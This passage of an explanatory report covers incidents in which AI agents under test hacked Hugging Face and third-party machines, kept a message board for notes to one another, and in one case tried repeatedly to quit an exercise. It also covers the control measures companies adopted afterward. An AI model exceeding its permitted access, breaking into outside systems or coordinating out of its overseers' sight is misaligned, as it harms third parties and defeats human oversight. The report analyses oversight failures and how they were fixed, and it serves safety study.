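The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

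OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. When engineers rebuilt the service during the July repairs, they accidentally cleared the message board, and agents had set up a new board by 8 July. If the responders had known what the other team saw in May, they would have had a reason to look for other places where agents could leave notes.

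### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed who must act on an alert and how fast. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

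Under OpenAI's own wording, people still have to stop the activity, although Nolan (2026) describes the pause as automatic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI is building software that would end a test if nobody responded to the alert.

The new rule changes the default, which may matter more than the speed. On 27 June the responders knew which test had caused the alert and let the test continue. Under the rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could establish that nothing was wrong. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, although the company now knows what to look for.

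OpenAI also plans to specify the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, which teams must join a response, and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. These plans address the failures in May and June more directly than a better classifier would.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the AI companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

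### Gaps between people and gaps in the software

Before the break-in, OpenAI's worst gaps were between its own teams, where useful information did not reach the people who needed it. Anthropic's main gap was between two companies, and Meta had a similar problem. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system, and blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

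An outside tester can do this monitoring itself. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute discovered unsanctioned activity by GPT-5.6 Sol on 28 July because the institute's own security monitoring detected an unusual data transfer.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to run a monitor that can end the exercise and alert a person. It also asks them to write prompts that give the model an order, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. A false claim that it had no access may have made it easier for Claude to treat real systems as simulated.

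Other gaps were technical, and a clearer division of responsibility would not have closed them. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. Both companies also gave models tasks that the models could not complete as intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the break-in, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution.

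In Anthropic's January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine. A person or a monitor following the run could have detected the repeated attempts and ended it. Across the four incidents, runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time to step in.

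METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from the investigation and covers how far AI speeds up the company's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. No one has yet publicly answered Casar's question about who was supposed to review the network logs.
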